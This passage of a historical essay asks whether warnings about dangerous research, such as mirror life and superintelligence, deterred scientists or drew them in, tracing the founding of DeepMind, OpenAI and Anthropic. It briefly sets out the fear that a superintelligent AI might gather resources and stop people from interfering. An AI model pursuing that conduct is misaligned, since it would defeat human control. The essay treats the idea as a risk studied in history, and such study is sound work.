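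If fewer young people study dangerous viruses in the next few years, that alone won't show that this policy was the cause, because young biomedical scientists in general were already becoming discouraged. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers shortly after the government began changing how it funds science in early 2025. Barely half expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier, and the share who expected to stay in the United States had dropped by 21 points. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), the team had approached more than 13,000 people. Only about 7% are therefore in the results, and unhappy people may have been more likely to answer. A fair test of the new policy would have to compare virologists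 with other biomedical trainees, as Furman and colleagues compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be a cell built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against doing so. They feared that a mirror bacterium could escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Viruses and other natural predators of bacteria might not recognise it either, so it could spread with little to stop it.

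Some of those who signed had worked towards mirror-image organisms themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell but gave up after examining the risks. Unlike the critics of the bird flu experiments, she was warning people off her own project. She is a clear case of a scientist deterred by conscience, which is surprisingly rare among the virologists. She was also better placed than Berg was in 1971, because she and her co-authors had worked out the danger in detail before anyone could do the experiment.

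It is hard to say how much work the warning stopped. The journalist Tom Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group seems to be trying to make a mirror organism now, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years. So the warning may have ended a few projects, but most of the people it is meant to deter have not started their careers. Scientists first warned in 1992 that mirror life could be dangerous, but that earlier warning did not prevent the later projects.

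Scientists seem to disagree less about whether to create mirror life than about how to regulate the research. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating it is a very bad idea. But Huxiu reports that researchers are divided over whether governments should ban the work at this stage. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists who want a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Deciding which research to restrict is difficult because many biologists study mirror-image proteins with no interest in building a mirror cell. These proteins last longer in the body than natural ones and may make good drugs.

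The 2026 American policy addresses mirror life in two footnotes, which bar federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It doesn't mention mirror molecules. The international response has looked further ahead than the American one, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how scientists in other countries have taken up the question. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built some of the parts.

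Mirror life is so far the best example of a warning that would-be builders accepted. They raised the alarm before there were laboratories, students or companies whose future depended on the work. Adamala gave up one project, whereas a young virologist who gave up gain-of-function work in 2014 might have lost years of training. The warning was also more believable because it came from people who had wanted to do the work and had something to lose by calling it dangerous. Nobody could dismiss them as outsiders attacking a field they did not understand, as Racaniello's allies had dismissed Lipsitch's group.

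However, an early warning from an insider does not guarantee restraint. Szilard was a would-be builder when he asked for secrecy in 1939, before any bomb project existed, but within months his fear of Germany led him to press for a bomb. The influenza researchers who stopped in 2012 were also builders, and they resumed work a year later. No one believes a rival state is racing to build mirror life, and none of its promised benefits require making a whole organism. Those conditions might explain the restraint on mirror life better than the timing or source of the warning.

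Scientists' promises not to make mirror organisms may also not last. The warning is easy to heed because those who give up mirror organisms can keep making mirror molecules, and others can go on trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. But the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an international group of experts, warned at the end of 2025 that such research could inadvertently make a mirror cell possible. A terrorist, a hostile government or a curious scientist might then build one using methods developed by people who had promised never to do so.

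## Warnings about superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2000–2016

Kate Adamala gave up her mirror cell after concluding that it could cause a catastrophe. Several founders of the leading AI companies came to the same conclusion about their own work but carried on. They feared that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might pursue its goals at the cost of human lives. Most of them expected it to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.

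In 2000 hardly anyone was trying to build AGI, and most AI researchers dismissed the idea that it might arrive within a few decades. The first warnings could therefore deter few people. They circulated mainly among futurists who found thinking machines exciting and were more likely than most people to try to build one.

### Yudkowsky turns from building to warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade, taught himself programming and wanted to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalled in a New York Times profile (reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*) that Yudkowsky seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough to build it. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

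Yudkowsky hoped to make a "friendly" AI that would care about human well-being, but the more he studied the problem, the harder it looked. He came to think that intelligence and kindness are separate traits, so a machine would not become friendlier as it became smarter. A machine with almost any goal would also have reasons to gather resources and stop people from interfering. It might therefore destroy humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible.

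In 2000, Yudkowsky visited Webmind, an AI company that Goertzel ran, and tried to persuade its staff to slow down and concentrate on safety and ethics. The account comes from an essay by a Webmind developer, which danans summarises in *A Response to Yudkowsky and Soares's AGI Safety Book*.

Yudkowsky was one of the first people his own argument deterred. He was an ambitious amateur with no laboratory or working system to abandon, so the field lost little.

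### Legg, Hassabis and a talk on Halloween

Shane Legg entered AI because of a forecast rather than a warning. He was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast who expected computers to overtake the human mind within decades. Legg concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. According to TIME's profile, he took this seriously enough to return to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland. His thesis was titled "Machine Super Intelligence".

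In 2009, while working as a researcher at University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had done a doctorate in neuroscience because he wanted to build AGI. A blog post from that year shows that Legg was worried about superintelligence before DeepMind existed.

On Halloween that year, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a million billion calculations a second, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and access to supercomputers about a thousand times faster than a desktop, and a superintelligence might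 then suddenly appear. Legg also expected that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe.

Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to safety, because they worked independently in many parts of the world. He also thought it reckless to assume that AGI would take longer than Legg expected. He invited anyone with a good presentation on friendly AI to get in touch.

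Within a year, in 2010, Legg had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. The company aimed to build AGI, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Legg also led its work on making AGI safe. The rival argument is that if many groups were going to build AGI anyway, as Legg assumed in his slide, a worried person might reasonably want to belong to one of them. Wood does not record Legg making this argument.

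Fear of AGI seems to have influenced Hassabis's plan for building it much more than his decision to build it. He had already wanted to build it for years, and *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, portrays him as someone who values knowledge for its own sake. To reduce the danger, he imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded research centre, like wartime Los Alamos, where they could build a safe superintelligence without competitors rushing them.

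### Who paid for DeepMind

Few investors in 2010 would have considered funding a company that promised AGI. Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune from PayPal and Facebook, was an exception. He was also a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and DT Next reports that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to him.

Hassabis then had to win Thiel over. Business Insider reports that he prepared for a year before going to a party at Thiel's house to meet him. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are equal in value but have very different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

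Yudkowsky's introduction was the most concrete help that any early critic of AGI gave to a company trying to build it. But it was not a warning, and Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. He liked backing ideas that other investors rejected, and according to Mallaby, he stopped putting money into DeepMind by late 2012 partly because it had become too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's fears, comes closer to being someone the warnings drew in. His investment fund took part in two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Neither man went on to build AI himself, but a community that had formed partly around its dangers connected DeepMind's founders with investors when few other people would listen.

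Elon Musk's involvement with DeepMind began with a conversation with Hassabis at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Financial Advisor, Musk told Hassabis that one reason to colonise Mars was to have a refuge if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis answered that the AI would follow people there. In Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, it was Hassabis who raised the danger, which Musk had not considered. If Isaacson is right, Hassabis's warning about the technology he was building led Musk to invest in DeepMind.

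Fortune (2017) reports that worry drove Musk's investment. He told CNBC in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a profit. His money still helped the company grow, and so advanced the work he feared. It is also hard to tell worried investors from ordinary ones by what they buy. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, Musk joined the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in putting $40 million into Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain. Zuckerberg later called Musk's fears of AI "hysterical".

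Early in 2014 Musk tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis sold it to Google instead, mainly because Google could provide the computing power he needed. Musk had boasted about his stake in DeepMind to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which Mallaby thinks may have helped interest Google in buying it. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg did not see how much more important AI was than other new technologies.

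### Telling applicants about the danger

Legg told applicants to DeepMind how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose. He told TIME in 2023 that he did this "to see how they react to it", because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". He thought it was important that they could think comfortably about things well beyond the state of the art.

The practice was a warning, but he used it to test applicants' imagination. Those who did badly thought AGI was nonsense, so they had no reason to fear it. An applicant who agreed that AGI was close and might be catastrophic would have impressed him, unless the thought put them off the job. His interviews therefore probably favoured people who believed in the danger and still wanted the job. Researchers who did not believe in AGI could easily find work elsewhere, so the practice would have changed who worked at DeepMind more than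 how many people worked on AI.

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. Nobody has published a count of the applicants who turned DeepMind down after hearing Legg, and people who withdrew quietly would leave no record. By 2023, an AGI community that Legg had started inside the company had about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff. A larger share might have joined if the interviews had selected strongly for people preoccupied with AGI, though many such people don't join discussion groups.

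### *Superintelligence* and its readers

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had described attention hazards three years earlier, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine smarter than people might rapidly improve itself, and that the first project to build one might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Bostrom wanted developers to cooperate and solve the safety problem before building one. But a reader who accepted his argument could also conclude that it mattered enormously who built one first.

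Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That autumn he told students at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence, according to Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) describes the book's effect on the debate as outsized.

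Musk first responded to the danger by giving $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI safe. According to his own lawsuit, he later gave OpenAI $38 million. The same fear led him to fund both safety research and an AI laboratory, and the laboratory got almost four times as much.

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator (YC), had also read Bostrom's book. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

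### The emails of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman sent Musk the email that led to OpenAI. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop AI and proposed that "someone other than Google" build it first. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, he also suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought YC could hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, but the staff would be paid like start-up employees if the project succeeded.

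This is the best single piece of evidence for a recruitment effect in the history of AI. Altman would hardly have asked whether AI could be stopped unless he thought there might be a reason to stop it. Within three sentences, he concluded that it couldn't be stopped and proposed to build it himself.

However, the email has weaknesses as evidence. Altman was writing to Musk, a very rich man who had said publicly seven months earlier that AI was humanity's biggest threat, so he had good reason to open with that subject. His blog post makes it less likely that he invented the concern to appeal to Musk. But he didn't explain in the email why Google would do worse than anyone else, and a person who simply wanted to lead the most important project in the world could have written the same thing.

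Musk was interested, and on 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The project would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people. A board of five, including Musk and Altman, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Researchers would get shares in YC's companies, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also suggested holding back a letter calling for AI regulation until the project was under way, when he could present the letter as a result of the new work. Musk answered that night that he agreed with everything.

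In August 2015 DeepMind's safety board met at SpaceX. The board was meant to help keep DeepMind's technology safe under Google's ownership, and the company had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Mallaby, the two men heard DeepMind's plans, and Hassabis believed they then used what they heard to double-cross him by backing a competitor, OpenAI. The board failed as a safeguard, and the launch of OpenAI ended Hassabis's hope of uniting the best researchers in one team.

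Musk had agreed to Altman's plan two months before the meeting, so the meeting cannot have given him the idea, though it may have made him surer of it. DeepMind had tried to reassure some of its most worried critics by including them, but at least one was already planning a rival.

By November the founders were drafting legal documents. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before the organisation released any technology that could endanger humanity, and planned to mention this rule in employment contracts. Musk thought a nonprofit was probably the wrong structure, as OpenAI (2024) pointed out when it published the exchange during his lawsuit.

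Some people who feared AI disliked the plan to found OpenAI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say they advised Altman and Musk against it. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who moved in the same circles at the time, recalls that people discussed founding something like OpenAI but that the most careful thinkers opposed it. The launch dismayed Yudkowsky, who remembers thinking, "So this is what humanity will elect to do" (quoted on Quotewise), and describes crying late at night before going back to work.

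### What drew the first employees

The founders saw their announcement mainly as a way to hire people. Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, told Musk in November that the message had to appeal to researchers, or at least the ones they wanted. Musk thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing $1 billion. On 8 December he wrote that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. His draft opening admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers, but said the goal and structure were right.

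Neither his draft nor Altman's revision of it mentioned extinction or any other catastrophe. Both included promises to benefit humanity as a whole and to keep AI's power from being concentrated in a few hands. The message was more likely to attract people who didn't want Google to control AI than people frightened by reading Bostrom.

On the morning of OpenAI's launch, 11 December, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join, and asked whether he could raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. He reported that people were saying "bring on the deepmind offers" because they thought DeepMind did not have right on its side. The next day, the founders raised salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

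Some recruits gave up a lot of money. Brockman wrote in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Even with some YC shares on top of his salary, he probably took a large pay cut. John Schulman gave up much less, since DeepMind had offered him $250,000 and he thought he could get $300,000. In the laboratory markets that Schneider and colleagues ran, employers had to pay extra for work that people considered wrong. OpenAI seems to have been able to pay less than the market rate because its researchers thought the work was right. They may also have liked the freedom to publish and the chance to join talented colleagues at a new laboratory.

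Most of the researchers OpenAI hired would have been building AI anyway. Ilya Sutskever left Google, and others came from universities or had offers from its competitors. Altman's first email proposed hiring the top researchers, who were already in the field. If the warnings drew anyone into AI, the most likely cases are Altman, Musk and Brockman, who had been running or building other kinds of companies.

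Another warning came in January 2016, after OpenAI's launch. Someone whose name is redacted in the court record told Musk that making powerful AI freely available could increase the danger, because it would help unscrupulous people as much as careful ones. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The warning affected how much they planned to publish later, but not their decision to build AI.

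### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in April 2026, he testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about digital beings. He said Page used the word in a 2015 conversation in which Page also predicted that AI would bring utopia (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously.

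The dates make it hard to accept this as the cause. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, place the quarrel at a party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind after Musk fails to |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends Bostrom's book |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a new AI project to Musk |
| 24 June 2015 | Musk agrees to Altman's detailed plan |
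| July 2015 | Musk's birthday party |
| August 2015 | DeepMind's safety board meets at SpaceX |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI launches |

If the quarrel happened at that party, Musk had already agreed to the project. Isaacson puts it in 2013, so it could explain both Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind and his interest in Altman's email. Musk and Page were close friends who argued about AI more than once, so each account may describe a different evening. A jury would also find a single insult more compelling than a year of worry and a failed takeover.

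Musk told the court that Google then had the money, the computers and the talent, with no counterbalance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said Musk's real concern was beating Google. Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, even one with good intentions. He was answering a claim about Musk's attempts to take over the company, so that principle helped his case.

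On 18 May 2026 the jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Its finding was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because the verdict concerned a deadline, the jury did not decide whether fear, ambition or money led the founders to start OpenAI.

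The documents in the case are more useful than the verdict. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was writing privately to a colleague who already agreed with him, so he probably wasn't exaggerating to persuade. But he had also just told Brockman that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", which any competitor might say.

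An email from September 2017 shows the same mixture of motives in his co-founders. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority ownership and control. Sutskever and Brockman told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and now they feared that Musk could too. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. Few people volunteer that to a business partner, so it is probably true. But OpenAI was almost two years old by then, so the email is better evidence of their motives in 2017 than of their motives at the founding.

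Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, saw the Musk v. Altman trial as proof that the founders had wanted power. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" he asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. His institute had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. But wanting power does not rule out fear. Somebody who believes that whoever controls AGI will control the future has reason to seek that control out of fear, and may also enjoy the idea of having it.

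### Would AI have developed the same way without the warnings?

Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces a February 2023 tweet in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the tweet, Yudkowsky got Altman and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

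Altman was teasing a critic who had spent years saying that companies like his would kill everybody, and he was recalling a decision made almost eight years earlier. His claim about DeepMind's funding is sound, because Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check. Altman did not mention Yudkowsky in the email of May 2015, and Bostrom's book had by then carried similar arguments to a much wider audience. Yudkowsky may have influenced OpenAI indirectly.

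Yudkowsky also influenced people whose names went unrecorded. In 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction meant to teach readers to think clearly. The Times journalist who profiled him in 2025 wrote that he routinely met employees of top AI companies who said, a little sheepishly, that the book had inspired their choice of career. Some of Yudkowsky's young readers went to work for his own institute, while others took jobs at OpenAI and Google. But enjoying a novel by a man who feared AI is different from being recruited by his warning, and many of these readers would probably have gone into computing anyway.

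One argument against a recruitment effect is that scientific progress drew talent into AI. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, all then at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Companies rushed to hire people who understood the method, and Google hired all three the following year. In 2017 Sutskever explained recent progress to Musk by saying that neural networks were one of the oldest ideas in AI and had only needed modern hardware to work. He had no reason to mention warnings in that explanation, and he did not.

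Companies whose leaders did not fear superintelligence were already investing heavily in AI. Google started its own deep learning group, Google Brain, in 2011. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe people out. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Both laboratories would have existed even if Altman and Musk had never heard of superintelligence, and would have employed many of the people who went to OpenAI.

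Some people who believed the warnings also stayed in the field out of curiosity. Mallaby recounts that Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued his research if he thought governments would use AI to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 1954, Oppenheimer had also used the word "sweet" to describe the hydrogen bomb design. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, long before anyone warned him about them.

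Yudkowsky and Soares told Altman and Musk not to start OpenAI, but their warnings could still have helped cause it, because a warning can recruit people who accept the danger it describes and reject the advice that comes with it. Some people cite that advice as evidence against a recruitment effect, but it affects how much blame the two men deserve, not whether their warnings had an effect. Still, the founders' readiness to ignore the people who knew most about the danger suggests that they wanted to build AI for other reasons too. Musk had already tried to buy an AI company before he helped found OpenAI.

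DeepMind would probably have existed without the warnings, though perhaps later or in another form. Hassabis wanted to build AGI, and after 2012 investors would have been much easier to find. Legg might not have been a founder, but Kurzweil's optimism, rather than a warning, had brought him into the field.

OpenAI is a stronger case for a recruitment effect. By 2015 a talented researcher who wanted to work on AI could go to Google, Facebook or DeepMind. Altman and Musk told each other in private that they wanted to start another laboratory because they were afraid of who would otherwise control AGI. Without that fear, Musk would have lacked his stated reason to fund a nonprofit that promised him no return. Altman might still have started an AI company for profit, but with neither Musk's money nor a mission, he would have had trouble attracting Sutskever from Google.

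Neural networks and computer chips would have gone on improving without OpenAI, which had 55 employees in July 2017 and was a small part of the field. Its release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had a much larger effect on the pace of AI, because it started the present boom while other companies were cautious about releasing similar systems. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. Google had the people and the hardware to release its own chatbot, so the warnings of 2000 to 2015 probably brought the race forward by some years at most.

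## Anthropic and the charge that safety advocates sped up AI, 2017–2023

Yudkowsky had advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. Within two years, other people who feared superintelligence were giving it money and helping each other get jobs there. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their time and money. In 2021 some of them funded Anthropic, a new competitor whose founders had left OpenAI.

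Critics from the same circles accuse safety advocates of speeding up the technology they feared. Altman teasingly made this charge about Yudkowsky in a tweet, but the serious charge is against people who trained the models, funded them or encouraged others to help.

### A grant and a seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, compared with the $38 million Musk says he gave. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

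Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A close relationship might also make safety research more respectable and give safety researchers better careers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

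Open Philanthropy assumed that companies like OpenAI would go on building AI whether or not people worried about the technology helped them, but it did not claim, as in the rival argument, that OpenAI had to beat anyone.

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, while acknowledging that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

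OpenAI launched 15 months before the grant, so the grant cannot have created it. In an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone who had reread messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and therefore created its for-profit arm before 2019. Another participant wondered whether it would have run out before achieving enough to attract $1 billion from Microsoft. In a July 2017 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei named Moskovitz as one of OpenAI's three main donors. The grant therefore probably let OpenAI do more than it otherwise could have, and may also have kept it a pure nonprofit for longer.

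### Advice to take the jobs

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers, produced the podcast, with a subtitle about how to train for a job at OpenAI or DeepMind. In its *AI safety researcher career review*, the charity later reported that it had advised over 100 people on this path and that several already worked at those companies or at university centres.

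One of its examples was Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Catherine Olsson, who had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain, wrote a step-by-step guide for 80,000 Hours so others could copy them. She later joined Anthropic.

Several people out of 100 is not many, and Ziegler might have joined an AI company anyway, but OpenAI was still small enough that a few talented recruits could make a difference. Some of them took jobs studying the risks, so they would not count as builders. The charity's review also suggested that people who understood the dangers join teams that did not work on safety, where they might spread concern and rise into management. If a warning led someone to join such a team, it would have pulled talent in.

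80,000 Hours' advice became more cautious. In 2023, its article *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said the top three companies seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) announced a revised version and wrote that recent events had made them more concerned. The revised article, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023), still recommends some jobs at these companies, but acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of jobs there are likely to speed up the arrival of powerful AI.

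It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work if you refused. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another good applicant means more work gets done. The charity had helped people into these jobs and so had a reason to accept the excuse, which makes its rejection more persuasive.

### The break with OpenAI

Amodei went into AI because he wanted to understand intelligence, not because of a warning. He told Wiblin that he had first studied the physics of the brain, and had switched to AI when it began to work. He joined OpenAI in 2016 partly because it seemed a good place to think about safety. He thought AI could destroy humanity but, unlike Yudkowsky's institute, did not think this was the likely outcome. He said his own safety research might speed up progress "a little bit", though he expected the effect to be minor.

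Over the next three years Amodei and his colleagues did a great deal to speed up AI. They helped train GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that learn by predicting the next word of a text, each far larger than its predecessor. In January 2020 several of them published "scaling laws", which showed that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

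Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons for this work. The scaling laws justified the expense, and the researchers wanted AI that could read and write because it would be easier to teach human values to such a system. Amodei's comment to the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 supports the second reason. He said he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". Hao also reports that he wanted OpenAI to enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, to allow time to make them safe. Altman agreed to the larger models, and OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

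Fear of AI therefore gave these researchers a reason to build bigger models, though it was not OpenAI's only reason. Sutskever had long believed in scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT model, had no particular connection with the safety movement.

At least eleven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). They included Amodei, the former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, the former vice-president of safety and policy. In its May 2021 launch announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself a safety and research company and said it would develop large AI systems that people could steer and understand. The announcement did not mention a quarrel with OpenAI or any risk of catastrophe.

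Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not focused enough on safety. Hao adds that they distrusted Altman, who they felt had manipulated them over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3, and that Amodei wanted more control. One person who left with him told her that they were "on a clock", because the scaling laws meant that competing would soon cost too much. That sounds like a founder's ordinary worry about missing an opportunity, although someone who wanted a careful company at the frontier would have had the same deadline.

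The people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic were already helping to build AI, but the new company could also attract people who would not have worked for Altman. An engineer who joined in 2021 described it as "an extraordinarily good way to help make AI go well for humanity", and had written down in advance the events that would justify quitting.

### Money from people who were afraid

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had invested in DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. He had doubted that AI was dangerous until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He told Semafor he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". Moskovitz also invested in that round. According to Anthropic, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist, led the next round in 2022.

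From the start, Tallinn was glad to see a company focused on safety but thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up the race. In 2023 he said "Plan A failed" and was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause.

Tallinn still doesn't think refusing to invest would obviously have been better. He argues that ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and he says he spends his profits on safety research. He is probably right about the funding, though he allows that investors who shared the founders' worries may have helped with early recruitment. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans. His refusal counts as deterrence, but Anthropic still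 raised the money.

### The 2023 argument for building

In *Core views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic explained why people who fear AI should build it. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may equal or surpass people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade, because models keep improving as developers use more computing power.
2. Nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave well reliably.
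3. Researchers make progress on such problems mainly by experimenting on real systems.
4. The worst problems may appear only in systems near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models.
5. Paying for access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need to retrain models and examine their inner workings.
6. An organisation that puts safety first must therefore build models near the frontier itself.

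The rival argument depends on who builds AI first, while Anthropic's depends on researchers needing access to frontier models. Anthropic's argument could therefore hold even if every other company were careful. It could also fail even if rivals were reckless, for example if a government made companies open their models to outside researchers. To justify selling its models, Anthropic needs another premise, that only a commercial business can afford to stay near the frontier.

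Both arguments assume that powerful AI is coming anyway. Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, which would be hard to justify if staying out could prevent it. It wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for what it expected. Later it made the rival argument openly, calling its position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier instead of less careful ones. An internet commenter, kouteiheika, quoted that passage in December 2025.

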